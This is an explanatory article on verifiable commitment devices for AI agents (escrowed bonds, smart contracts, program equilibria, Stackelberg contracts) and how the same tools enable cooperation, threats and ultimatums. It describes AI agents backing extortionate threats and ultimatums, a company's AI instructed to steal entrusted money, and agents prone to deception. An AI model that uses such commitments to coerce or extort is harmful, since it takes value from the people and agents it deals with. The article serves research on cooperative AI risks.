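# Verifiable commitments between AI agents: cooperation, threats and ultimatums

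## Commitments, promises, threats and ultimatums

In game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment is a step by which an agent removes some of its own later options or attaches a penalty to them. The means of doing this, such as a signed contract or a deposit that the agent would forfeit by backing out, is called a commitment device. A commitment is verifiable if the other party can check it before acting.

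People usually find it slow and expensive to bind themselves to a course of action and to prove that they have done so. AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out tasks for a person or an organisation, may soon do both cheaply. For instance, an agent could put money under the control of public code, or let a trading partner read the program that makes its decisions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues for building such tools, because rational parties sometimes miss out on mutually beneficial deals when they cannot credibly commit. But an agent could use the same tools to back a threat or a take-it-or-leave-it demand. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that assistants that are better able to commit are more likely to get their own way, possibly to the detriment of others.

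### Gaining by losing an option

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. With some made-up numbers (driver A's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver does better to swerve if they expect the other to go straight, and to go straight if they expect the other to swerve. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one won by A and one by B, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur. Now suppose that A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in full view of B, as in Collins's version in *Strategic moves and commitment*. A can no longer swerve, so B must choose between −1 for swerving and −10 for going straight. B swerves, and A benefits from having given up the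 option to swerve.

The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) built a general account of bargaining on the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If he merely says that $16,000 is his limit, the seller won't believe him, because the seller can see that he would still gain $2,000 by buying at $18,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Buying at $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller sees the bet, he can only accept $16,000 or keep the house.

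The size of the penalty matters. If the buyer had staked only $1,000, he would still gain $1,000 by giving in and paying $18,000, and the seller would know it. To rule out every price above $16,000, he has to stake at least $4,000, his entire gain from buying at that price.

### Promises, threats and warnings

A promise is a commitment to do something the other party wants, usually on a condition. Schelling pointed out that law textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. A company that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because it would have no way to make its promises believable.

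A threat is a commitment to hurt the other party unless it complies, by doing something the threatener would otherwise rather not do. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) gives the example of someone who threatens to blow up both people in a room unless the other closes the window. The listener will ignore this unless the speaker has left himself no choice. Schelling preferred to use the term "warning" when the speaker would want to do the act anyway, as when you tell a trespasser that you will call the police. To make a warning credible, the speaker only needs to give the listener evidence of what it wants, while a credible threat requires something that will make the speaker act against its wishes when the time comes.

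Promises are harder to pin down than they look. Schelling gave a game in which one player, Column, moves first and chooses left or right, and the other, Row, replies with top or bottom (Row's payoff comes first):

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| Row plays bottom | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

With no commitments, Column plays left and Row replies with top, so Column gets 5. Row would like Column to play right, and might threaten to answer left with bottom. That threat fails by itself because Column would still get 1 from left but 0 from right, where Row's best reply is also bottom. Row has to add a promise to answer right with top, so that Column gets 4 from right and only 1 from left. Column benefits when Row keeps the promise, but still gets 1 less than if Row had been unable to promise anything. Schelling concluded that it is probably best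 to treat "threat" and "promise" as names for different aspects of one tactic, conditional self-commitment. The two words remain useful as long as one remembers that a threat may need a promise to work.

### Ultimatums and the disagreement outcome

An ultimatum is a final demand backed by a commitment to accept nothing less. The house buyer who made the bet issued one. Game theorists study a simplified version called the ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a single offer of how to divide 10 dollars and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share; otherwise both get nothing.

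The way to solve the game is to start at the end. Suppose that offers come in whole dollars and that both players care only about their own money. A responder who faces an offer of 1 dollar compares 1 with 0 and accepts, and does the same for any larger offer. The proposer can work this out in advance, so it offers 1 dollar and keeps 9. (It could even offer nothing, if it were sure that a responder with nothing to gain or lose would say yes.)

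Suppose the responder announces beforehand, "I will refuse less than 5." If the proposer believed this, it would offer 5. But the announcement doesn't change the payoffs. If the proposer offers 1 dollar, refusing still costs the responder 1 dollar, and there is no later round where a reputation for toughness could earn it back. A proposer that knows the responder is purely self-interested therefore ignores the announcement.

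The plans "offer 5" and "refuse anything below 5" form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player would gain by changing its own plan while the other's stayed fixed. The responder loses nothing by planning to refuse low offers as long as nobody makes one. Game theorists exclude such cases with a stricter standard called subgame perfection, which requires each plan to be the best available at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. The responder's plan fails this standard if it has only been announced, but a responder that had really bound itself beforehand would have no decision left to reconsider.

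The disagreement outcome is what each party gets if they make no deal. In the ultimatum game, it is zero for both. In the house sale, the seller keeps the house and the buyer keeps his money. Bargainers sometimes try to change the disagreement outcome. Suppose two parties would divide 10 dollars so that each gains equally over its disagreement outcome. If both get nothing without a deal, they take 5 each. If one can arrange for failure to cost the other 4 dollars, the one making the threat gets 7 and the other gets 3, since each is then 7 dollars better off than with no deal. Schelling distinguished this kind of threat, which he traced to the mathematician John Nash, from a threat tied to one particular demand.

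### Extortion and some hard cases

Extortion is using a threat of harm to obtain a transfer that leaves the target worse off than if the threatener had stayed away. The comparison is with the threatener's absence rather than the disagreement outcome, because the extortionist made the disagreement outcome bad. A family that pays a ransom does better than if talks had failed and the hostage had died, so by that measure the payment appears to benefit both sides. But the family is still worse off than if there had been no kidnapping.

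A strike notice is a warning if the workers would rather stop work than continue at the wage offered. If the strike would cost them more than the few cents an hour in dispute, the notice is a threat and needs a commitment to make it credible. Schelling described union officials who stir up their members before a negotiation so that the negotiators could not accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to. Neither the warning nor the threat is extortion as long as the firm does better employing these workers at the higher wage than it would if they had never come to work there.

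A seller who names a final price may only be reporting that another customer will pay it. If the seller has bound itself to refuse a lower price it would otherwise accept, the final price is an ultimatum. It also contains a threat, because the seller has committed to walk away from a sale it would prefer to no sale. Still, the worst the seller can do is leave the buyer with the disagreement outcome, and a buyer who accepts is better off than if the two had never met.

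A ransom demand combines a threat to harm the hostage with a promise to release the hostage on payment, and the kidnapper has to make both believable. The promise may be harder to make believable. Schelling observed that a kidnapper might be willing to release the hostage but find no way for the hostage to make a binding promise not to inform on him.

Refusing to trade is the most awkward case. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* lists it with beating someone up and ruining their reputation among the costs a threatener can impose. It is a threat whenever the refuser would rather trade, but whether it can be extortion depends on the history. A stranger who refuses to deal with a factory leaves it in the same position as if the stranger had never existed. But if a supplier that has served the factory for ten years walks out today, production stops, whereas the factory would probably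 have found a different supplier if this one had never existed. The definition compares the target's position with what it would be in the threatener's absence, but doesn't specify when that absence begins. Someone has to choose a date, and whether the refusal counts as extortion may depend on it.

### Being bound, proving it, and telling the other side in time

People often conflate three properties of a commitment: whether an agent is bound, whether it can prove that it is bound, and when the other side finds out. Schelling illustrated the difference with railway strikers in Japan who sat on the tracks to stop the trains. An engine driver could respond by setting the throttle to slow and climbing down, so that he could no longer stop the train. The strikers could prevent this by locking themselves to the tracks and throwing away the key, but only if, before the driver left the controls,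 they convinced him that the lock was real.

An agent that binds itself but cannot show this to others gives up flexibility for nothing. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä mentions the systems that the Soviet Union presumably built to launch nuclear retaliation from sensor readings alone, and finds it odd that the Soviets chose to tell outsiders little about them.

Commitments also vary in how firmly they bind. In the house sale, the seller could find the person holding the buyer's bet and offer a modest sum to cancel it, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the holder will collect nothing. The bet binds the buyer only to the extent that its holder is hard to reach or unwilling to cancel it.

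Schelling imagined people bargaining by letter, with each offer binding its sender once signed. The buyer signs an offer to buy at $16,000, the seller signs one to sell at $19,000, and the letters cross in the post. Both commitments are real and provable, but no sale takes place, even though many prices would have suited both parties. This problem underlies the worry about commitment races, in which each agent hurries to bind itself before the others do.

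### How AI agents could bind themselves

Leskelä, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, classified the methods advanced AI systems might use to make commitments and assessed whether each would cover a wide range of agreements, work for many AI designs, and enable agreements worth more than the resources it used.

One approach is transparency, where agents can read each other's code and so check what the others will do. Program games, in which players hand their decisions to programs that read one another, assume this transparency. Leskelä doubted that the approach suits current AI, since large trained systems are about as opaque as brains. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that an owner may alter code after the inspection. Attested hardware addresses the problem of later alterations by having a chip sign a statement of exactly which program it is running, which a distant party can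 check. However, this does not make an opaque program easier to understand.

Another approach is to enforce the commitment through a simple automatic mechanism outside the agent. With an escrowed bond, a third party holds money that the agent loses if it breaks its word. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that makes payments when its conditions hold. As Chan and colleagues describe it, one agent writes and deploys the contract, and the other can verify the terms. The main limit is information, since a contract about a building's condition is useless without a reliable digital source for that condition. Language-model agents can already use such tools, at least in games. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, let agents negotiate their own contracts, some of which compiled to code, and found that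 these could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

Agents could also rely on others to vouch for them. Leskelä considered a trusted arbitrator, a system with far more computing power than the parties, which would judge whether each one intends to keep its word. Running it might take more resources than the deals are worth. A network of trust would take fewer. If A trusts B because they share components, and B trusts C because of their past dealings, then A and C can reach an agreement through B.

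Delegation works by changing who does the bargaining. A company can hand negotiations to a manager whose job is to keep it in the market regardless of profits, and rivals will then expect a different response to their threats. An AI developer could do something similar by training an agent for one particular negotiation and letting the other side watch the training. Chan and colleagues note that a user may still be able to escape this commitment by shutting the agent down.

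The remaining approach, and the oldest, is repeated dealing, where an agent keeps its word because others can punish it later if it doesn't. Leskelä thought this was unreliable when the stakes rise over time, because an agent may behave honestly in small matters so that it can cheat in a large one.

A cryptographic commitment seals a message so that the sender cannot change it later and nobody can read it early. This is enough for exchanging sealed offers, but it does not bind the sender to any action. Binding an agent to an action requires a way to enforce it, such as a bond the agent would lose if it broke the commitment or a program that controls the money.

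## Why one device can serve both promises and threats

An escrowed bond puts a price on an action in the same way whether the other side would welcome the result or dread it. This is the core of the argument that commitment devices are neutral between promises and threats.

### One bond, two uses

Suppose a buyer pays 5 in advance for goods that are worth 7 to the buyer and 3 to the seller. If the seller delivers, each side gains 2. But once paid, the seller would be 3 better off keeping the goods, and a buyer who foresees this won't pay. The seller can solve the problem by depositing a bond of more than 3, which it forfeits if it fails to deliver. With a bond of 4, for example, keeping the goods would gain the seller 3 and cost it 4, so it delivers.

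In an ultimatum game with 10 to divide, a responder that cares only about money would accept an offer of 1. But suppose it first deposits a bond of 8, which it forfeits if it accepts less than 8. Accepting 7 would then leave it with −1, while refusing would leave it with 0, so it would refuse 7 or anything lower. A proposer that has checked the bond offers 8 and keeps 2, because it would get nothing by offering less.

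The seller and the responder each want the other side to believe that they will do something they would rather not do when the time comes. The seller would gain 3 by breaking its word, and the responder would gain up to 7. As in Schelling's house sale, the penalty has to be larger than the gain. To collect the penalty, the holder of the bond only has to establish what the agent did, such as whether the goods arrived or which offer the agent accepted. The holder doesn't need to know whether the other party was better off. So a device that can make a promise believable can do the same for a threat that is equally tempting to break, provided that the holder can observe the threatened action as easily as the promised one.

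Some enforcers consider the purpose of a commitment. Courts generally refuse to enforce agreements to commit a crime, whereas a smart contract pays out whenever its condition holds. But legal review stops only some coercive commitments. A judge might well enforce the responder's bond, because driving a hard bargain is legal.

The argument also assumes that the other party can see the commitment clearly. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that if the second player observes the first player's choice with even a slight chance of error, the advantage of committing first disappears, at least when neither player randomises. Suppose the buyer fully expects the seller to post a bond. If the buyer's check finds no bond, the buyer will blame a faulty check and pay anyway. The seller then has no reason to post the bond, so the buyer was wrong to expect it. The responder's bond fails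 in the same way if depositing the money costs anything. Making verification more reliable therefore strengthens threats as well as promises.

### What it costs to succeed

Neither the seller nor the responder loses its bond if its commitment works as intended. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) makes the general point that announcing a payment scheme is free, and players pay only what they promised for the outcome that occurs. A penalty attached to any other outcome costs nothing, even if the penalty is the reason that outcome didn't occur.

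However, an agent has to keep a promise that works, while it never has to carry out a threat that works. A seller that makes a hundred such promises must hand over goods that it values at 3 each time, or 300 in total. A responder that makes a hundred such demands and meets no resistance collects 800 without having to refuse anything. An agent can even threaten to do something that would leave it 50 worse off in order to obtain 5, if it is sure that the target will give in.

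A responder whose threat fails loses money, whereas a seller whose promise attracts no buyer keeps its goods. If the proposer doesn't see the responder's bond, or has already bound itself to offer less than the responder demands, the responder has to turn the offer down. How confident the responder needs to be depends on what it would have received without the threat. Demanding 8 is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in eight when it would have received 1, or above five in eight when it would have received 5.

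Reputation is an older way to make threats believable, but it removes much of their cost advantage over promises. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that an agent can develop a reputation for carrying out threats that hurt it only if it accepts the losses and also escapes later punishment. An honest seller builds its reputation through trades it wanted to make anyway. A verifiable bond lets both kinds of agent do without a track record, which saves the threatener more than the seller.

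Promises and threats differ in whether the other party wants to verify the bond. A buyer wants the seller's bond to work and will help to check it, but the target of a threat would prefer that the bond didn't exist and may avoid looking at it if it can.

### Programs that read each other

The best-known demonstration that commitment can produce cooperation uses the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, described it with two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Opening the space is cooperating, and keeping it closed is defecting. With some made-up payoffs (A's comes first):

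| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

By defecting, each programmer gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Both therefore defect and get 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. Only the order of the four payoffs matters for what follows.

Tennenholtz let each player submit a program that could read the other player's program before choosing. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other program defects, which leaves that player with at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing its program, even though they play only once. Tennenholtz called a pair of programs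 with this property a program equilibrium.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, because a player who switches to a different program still faces a defector. Readable code makes cooperation possible here but doesn't guarantee it.

Only the first half of Tennenholtz's program needs a commitment. Each player would want to defect against a different program anyway, so the second half is a warning in Schelling's sense, not a threat. This changes when Tennenholtz extends the result to other games. The programs then play an agreed set of actions if all the texts match. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to its "threat point", the lowest payoff they can force on it when it responds as well as it can. These programs can support any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing or randomising independently, as long as each player receives at least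 its threat point. But punishing a player may also hurt the punisher, so this general result about cooperation depends on believable threats. In the ultimatum game, for instance, the responder can hold the proposer to 0 only by refusing money.

Comparing programs' texts is fragile, because an extra space is enough to make two programs different. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) describes an alternative called FairBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. Suppose the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were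 provable, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both FairBots cooperate.

Programs can also predict each other by running each other's code. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that programs limited to this method cannot reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes unless they share a source of random numbers.

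Program equilibrium remained largely theoretical for years, partly because trained networks are opaque. Lin and colleagues instead had language models write strategies as ordinary source code and revise them in response to the other player's code. This worked in several coordination games and in a cooperative foraging task. The players in these tasks mostly wanted the same things, so the results are little evidence of how such agents would use threats.

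### A theorem that supports fair and unfair deals

In game theory, folk theorems show that players who meet repeatedly can sustain many different outcomes by punishing anyone who deviates. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that players can reach the same range of outcomes in any two-player game played once, as long as they have a rich enough set of commitment devices.

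Kalai and colleagues first had to stop conditional commitments from contradicting each other. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices can satisfy both. They therefore made each device respond to the other player's device rather than to the action that device produces. Every pair of devices then leads to exactly one pair of actions. Commitment was also voluntary, since a player could always play the original game without committing.

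One of their examples is a game in which each player can fight or relinquish (player 1's payoff comes first):

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 fights | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| Player 1 relinquishes | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so without commitments both fight and get 2 each. Doing better requires one of them to relinquish. In Kalai and colleagues' construction, each player submits a device containing a proposed lottery over the four outcomes, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both players propose the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. Neither player can rig the draw, because the fractional part is uniformly random as long as one of the numbers is. If the players propose different lotteries, the devices play the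 fallback actions, so in this game both fight.

Suppose both players propose a lottery with an even chance of either one relinquishing. Each gets 5 on average, and a player who proposed something else would get 2. If both instead propose a lottery in which player 2 relinquishes 80 per cent of the time and player 1 relinquishes otherwise, player 1 gets 8 on average and player 2 gets 2. This is also an equilibrium, because player 2 would still get only 2 by proposing a different lottery. With odds of 79 to 21, player 2 would average 2.1 and would do worse by proposing a different lottery. By the same theorem, the reverse split is an equilibrium, and so is both players fighting for 2 each.

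The theorem therefore shows which outcomes commitment devices make possible, but not which one will occur. It gives no reason to expect agents with good devices to reach a fair outcome, or even an efficient one. If player 2 expects player 1 to propose the 80–20 lottery, player 2 can do no better than propose it too, so a player has an advantage if it can be the first to announce a proposal it cannot change.

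Kalai and colleagues recognised that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They imagined an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one, and thought the parties would probably agree on one by talking first. They also suggested that a narrower set of devices, leading only to efficient or "fair" outcomes, might be desirable. One of their contracts does something like this for two players who both want an indivisible item. The player who gets the item has a payoff of 3 and the other has 2, but both get 0 if they don't settle who gets it. Each player submits a sealed envelope containing the number 1 or 2. Player 1 gets the item if the numbers match, and player 2 gets it if they don't. Either player can secure an average payoff of 2.5 by picking a number at random, whatever the other does.

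### When the power to commit helps or hurts

Players can sometimes benefit from much simpler commitments. Renou (2009), in *Commitment games*, studied players who give up some of their strategies before playing the game that remains. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times, self-interested players normally defect in every round. They have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Renou showed that giving up strategies beforehand can lead to efficient outcomes in such games.

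Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006), in *Bilateral Commitment*, studied two players whose actions lie on a scale, such as tax rates. Both players rule out parts of the scale at the same time, then each chooses from what is left. Every equilibrium outcome of the original game remains available, because each player can bind itself to its equilibrium action. That action is the best reply to the other's, so neither player would gain by binding itself differently. This reasoning requires commitments to be free, certain to hold and permanent.

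Even then, the reassurance is limited, because the commitment stage adds new outcomes and the players may end up at one of those instead. In some of them, one player leads and the other has to follow. Bade and colleagues found that the available outcomes are almost never fully efficient, though in some games both players can do better than they could without commitments. In their model of tax competition, for example, two countries could moderate a race to the bottom by each restricting its own range of tax rates.

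As Geffner recounts, the economists Jackson and Wilkie showed that an efficient equilibrium can break down once each player can make a binding promise to pay the other. One player may profit by paying for a move to an outcome that is better for itself but worth less in total.

Geffner studied a similar problem in giving advice. A sender knows which of two equally likely states is the true one and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action. In one example, the payoffs are as follows (the sender's comes first):

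| | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State L | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| State R | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |

The sender wants action 0 in both states, so the receiver learns nothing from its advice. The receiver expects 2 from action 0 and 1 from action 1, so it chooses action 0. The sender gets 4 and the receiver gets 2 on average, for a total of 6.

Suppose both players can now commit simultaneously to transfer or destroy money, depending on the action and the state, which an enforcer verifies afterwards. In one equilibrium, they commit that if the receiver takes action 0 in state R, the sender will destroy 5 and the receiver will destroy 12. The sender now prefers action 1 in that state, because action 0 would leave it with −1. Its advice becomes useful, and the receiver follows it by taking action 0 in state L and action 1 in state R, so neither player destroys any money. On average, the sender gets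 2 and the receiver gets 3, so the total falls to 5.

The sender would be better off under the original arrangement, but can't restore it by withdrawing its own commitment. If it did, the receiver would go back to ignoring the advice, and the receiver's commitment would still stand. Taking action 0 every time would then give the receiver −4 on average, so it would take action 1 and the sender would get 0. To make action 0 worthwhile again, the sender would have to pay the receiver 5 on average, more than the 4 it would gain. The receiver's commitment therefore works as a threat. It raises the receiver's payoff by 1 and lowers the sender's by 2, and the receiver loses nothing by making it because it succeeds. The same game with commitments also has an equilibrium with a total of 6, so the loss isn't inevitable.

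Being able to predict another agent can also help or hurt. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it will do. In the main example, Alice must decide whether to entrust $100,000 to a company's AI. If the AI is honest, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each, but the company might have instructed it to steal the money. Without simulation, Alice doesn't hand over the money. If she can test the AI for $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she tests it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without testing, while the company sends a dishonest AI 7 per cent of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

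In another of their games, the player who can simulate would rather not be able to. Here Row can simulate Column (Row's payoff comes first):

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays bottom | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column does better with left whatever Row does, so without simulation Column plays left, Row plays bottom, and Row gets 2. If Row can easily simulate Column, Column can choose right, expecting Row to discover this and play top. Row then gets 1 and Column gets 2. Easy simulation thus lets Column make a believable commitment that leaves Row worse off.

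In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) considered an AI that randomises in a way the simulation can't predict, so a test reveals only the probability of each action. In their version of the trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if the AI is honest and loses $100,000 if it steals. The company can send an AI that steals almost 17 per cent of the time, and Alice would still just break even by trusting it. That leaves her nothing to cover the cost of the test, so she doesn't run it, and there is again no deal. The test becomes useful again if Alice can choose to trust the AI only partially, because the company must then keep the AI honest about 88 per cent of the time to win her full trust.

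They also proved that this kind of simulation never helps if the AI can respond to the other player's move. Its owner can set such an AI to punish every move except the one the owner wants. In the ultimatum game, a company could deploy a responder that refuses anything less than nearly the whole 10. A proposer that tested the responder would have to give in and end up with almost nothing, minus the cost of the test. The proposer therefore does better not to test, and the threat then has no effect. But this defence works only if the proposer can avoid learning about the commitment, because a proposer that sees it for free has to respond to it.

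No simple rule is likely to cover every game. Kovařík and colleagues showed that deciding whether simulation adds an equilibrium that both players prefer is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for all large games.

### Do the gains from cooperation dominate?

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists commitment among the key capabilities that cooperation requires. In one of its examples, a self-driving car would let another car into its lane if the other could commit to crossing the lane rather than staying in it. On a larger scale, governments that agree to share medical supplies in a pandemic will be under great pressure to break the agreement when the pandemic arrives. But the paper warns that some cooperative capabilities are "closely related to coercive capabilities", and that it may be hard to learn one without the other.

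Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". They expect AI agents to get little trust by default, since the agents are easy to create and delete and may be good at deception. Commitments could help, and AI systems could make some that people can't, such as a commitment to erase private information. The same ability could also support threats and extortion, or let an agent shift risks onto others. Ransomware, for instance, works better if victims believe that paying will restore their data. They recommend looking for measures that favour the beneficial uses, but accept that these can't be fully separated from the harmful ones.

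Failed threats reduce total wealth, which weakens the argument that cooperation will dominate because trade is common and extortion is rare. In the examples at the start of this section, the seller's bond allows a trade that creates a total gain of 4, while the responder's bond moves 7 from the proposer to the responder and leaves the total at 10. If every threat succeeded, commitment devices would therefore increase total wealth, however unfairly they divided it. But each failed ultimatum destroys 10. If one in ten fails, an ultimatum destroys 1 on average, and four ultimatums cancel out the gain from one kept promise.

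This calculation probably overstates the devices' value. Many sellers can already rely on courts and reputation, so a bond gains them less than the full 4. Extortionists can't go to court, and a reputation for carrying out threats is hard to build, so a cheap verifiable bond may help them more. Potential targets may also spend money on protecting themselves, or give up profitable dealings to avoid exposure to threats. But some threats prevent harm, and Hammond and colleagues accept that deterrence can be desirable.

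A net benefit is most plausible for agents that don't know each other and have no court to turn to, because they might otherwise not trade at all. Even for these agents, Hammond and colleagues suggest an alternative that is less useful for making threats, which is to give each agent a unique identifier so that others can look up how it has behaved.

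## Ultimatums and the advantage of binding oneself first

In the $10 ultimatum game, a responder that cares only about money gets $1 if it cannot bind itself. The visible bond in the previous section raised this to $8, and a visible commitment to refuse anything below $9 would raise it to $9. The proposer would still make the only offer, but it would have to choose between keeping $1 and keeping nothing.

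Whether the responder can get the last dollar depends on how the proposer breaks a tie. If the responder demands all 10, the proposer gets nothing whether it agrees or not. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) describes two conventions for such ties. In the "strong" version, the player who moves second breaks ties in favour of the one who committed, so a demand for 10 succeeds. In the "weak" version, it breaks ties against the one who committed, so the responder can get at most 9. The examples below use the weak version unless otherwise noted.

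### Leaders and reverse leaders

A player that commits first, in full view of the others, is called a Stackelberg leader. The name comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed a market in which a dominant firm fixes its output before its rival does. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, give a small version of his problem (the leader's payoff comes first):

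| | Follower: normal output | Follower: low output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: normal output | 6, 6 | 10, 4 |
| Leader: high output | 4, 1 | 7, 2 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better with normal output whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also normal output, so each gets 6. But if the leader can visibly commit to high output, the follower cuts back to low output, which gives it 2 instead of 1. The leader then gets 7, so it gains 1 and the follower loses 4 compared with choosing at the same time.

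A reverse Stackelberg leader commits to a reply for each thing the other player might do, including each commitment the other might make. Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, illustrate this with the letters that a new British prime minister writes to submarine commanders, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An ordinary leader would let the enemy know that the letters order retaliation. A reverse leader would announce that Britain will order no retaliation if its enemies order none, and will otherwise attack first. (The real letters are secret, so they can do neither.)

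The extra power can help both sides. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, an ordinary leader gains nothing, because the other player will defect against any fixed choice. A reverse leader can commit to cooperate if the other player commits to cooperating, and to defect otherwise. The other player then gets 3 by committing and 1 by refusing, so both cooperate. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) makes the more general point that when players can commit to conditional plans, they can reach efficient outcomes that are not Nash equilibria of the original game.

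### Contracts as cuts in a game tree

*Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) works out what happens when several players can deploy smart contracts that read one another. It represents a game as a tree, where each fork belongs to the player who chooses there and each tip lists every player's payoff if play ends there. Without contracts, one solves the game by starting at the tips and working back, as with the ultimatum game.

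They then add a new kind of move, in which a player deploys a contract. Only the options a contract rules out matter to the other players, so deploying one amounts to cutting some of the player's own branches off the tree. The cut must leave a way to continue from every fork, and it must remove the same options at any forks the player could not tell apart during play. Each possible cut produces a smaller tree, and the contract move is a choice among these smaller trees. Working back from the tips still solves the enlarged game. A player may cut nothing, so the chance to deploy the first contract never hurts the player who has it.

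When two players have contracts, the first player can specify in advance which branches it will remove in response to each contract the second player might deploy. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach proved that a single contract makes its owner a Stackelberg leader. In a two-player game with two contracts, the player whose contract comes first becomes a reverse Stackelberg leader.

The tree for the 10-dollar game has one fork for the proposer, with a branch for each offer, and each branch leads to a fork where the responder accepts or refuses. Working through the possible contracts gives these results:

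| Who has a contract | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 1 |
| Proposer only | 9 | 1 |
| Responder only | 1 | 9 |
| Proposer first, then responder | 9 | 1 |
| Responder first, then proposer | 1 | 9 |

A proposer gains nothing from having the only contract, because ruling out every offer but one is the same as making that offer. A responder with the only contract commits to rejecting every offer below 9. If both have contracts and the responder's comes first, the responder makes the same commitment whatever contract the proposer deploys. The proposer could still bind itself to offer 1, but the responder would refuse and both would get nothing, so the proposer offers 9.

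If the proposer's contract comes first, it rules out every offer except $1, again regardless of what the responder deploys. A responder that then bound itself to refuse would only lose its dollar. So when both players have contracts, the one whose contract comes first gets $9, regardless of who makes the offer.

On a blockchain, the network's procedures determine the order in which players commit. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, treat this order as random. Each player in the 10-dollar game would then receive 5 dollars on average, although every split would be 9 to 1. A player that could influence the order would pay up to 8 dollars to commit first.

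Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach also give a quick way to solve games with two contracts. It lists the outcomes that the first contract's owner can bring about, including an outcome if the other player prefers it to something else the owner could impose. In the 10-dollar game, the responder can impose 0 on the proposer, so it can obtain any split that leaves the proposer more than 0. With an unlimited number of contracts, however, finding the solution is PSPACE-hard, so no known method is practical for all large games. Agents in a big market might be able to bind themselves without being able to work out the best way to do it.

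### Which games contracts change

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if its equilibrium payoffs stay the same when the players receive contracts, in any order. If a game is not resilient, some player has a "Stackelberg attack", a contract that improves its own result or worsens the others'. The 10-dollar game is not resilient, since the responder's contract alone reverses the split. In their example, one player holds a coin and the other can set off a nuclear war. The second player's threat to start the war unless it gets the coin is not credible until a contract makes it automatic.

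A game is resilient if all the players have the same favourite outcome and would reach it anyway. Beyond that simple case, resilience is hard to check in general, though there is an efficient test for two-player games in which each player sees every earlier move. Landis and Schwartzbach also proved that a game which is resilient when a given number of players have contracts stays resilient when fewer do. The reverse fails, as one of their three-player games shows. The payoffs below are made up to fit their ranking of the outcomes:

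| Outcome | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks B, and B plays left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| A picks B, and B plays right | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| A picks C, and C plays left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| A picks C, and C plays right | 1 | 1 | 3 |

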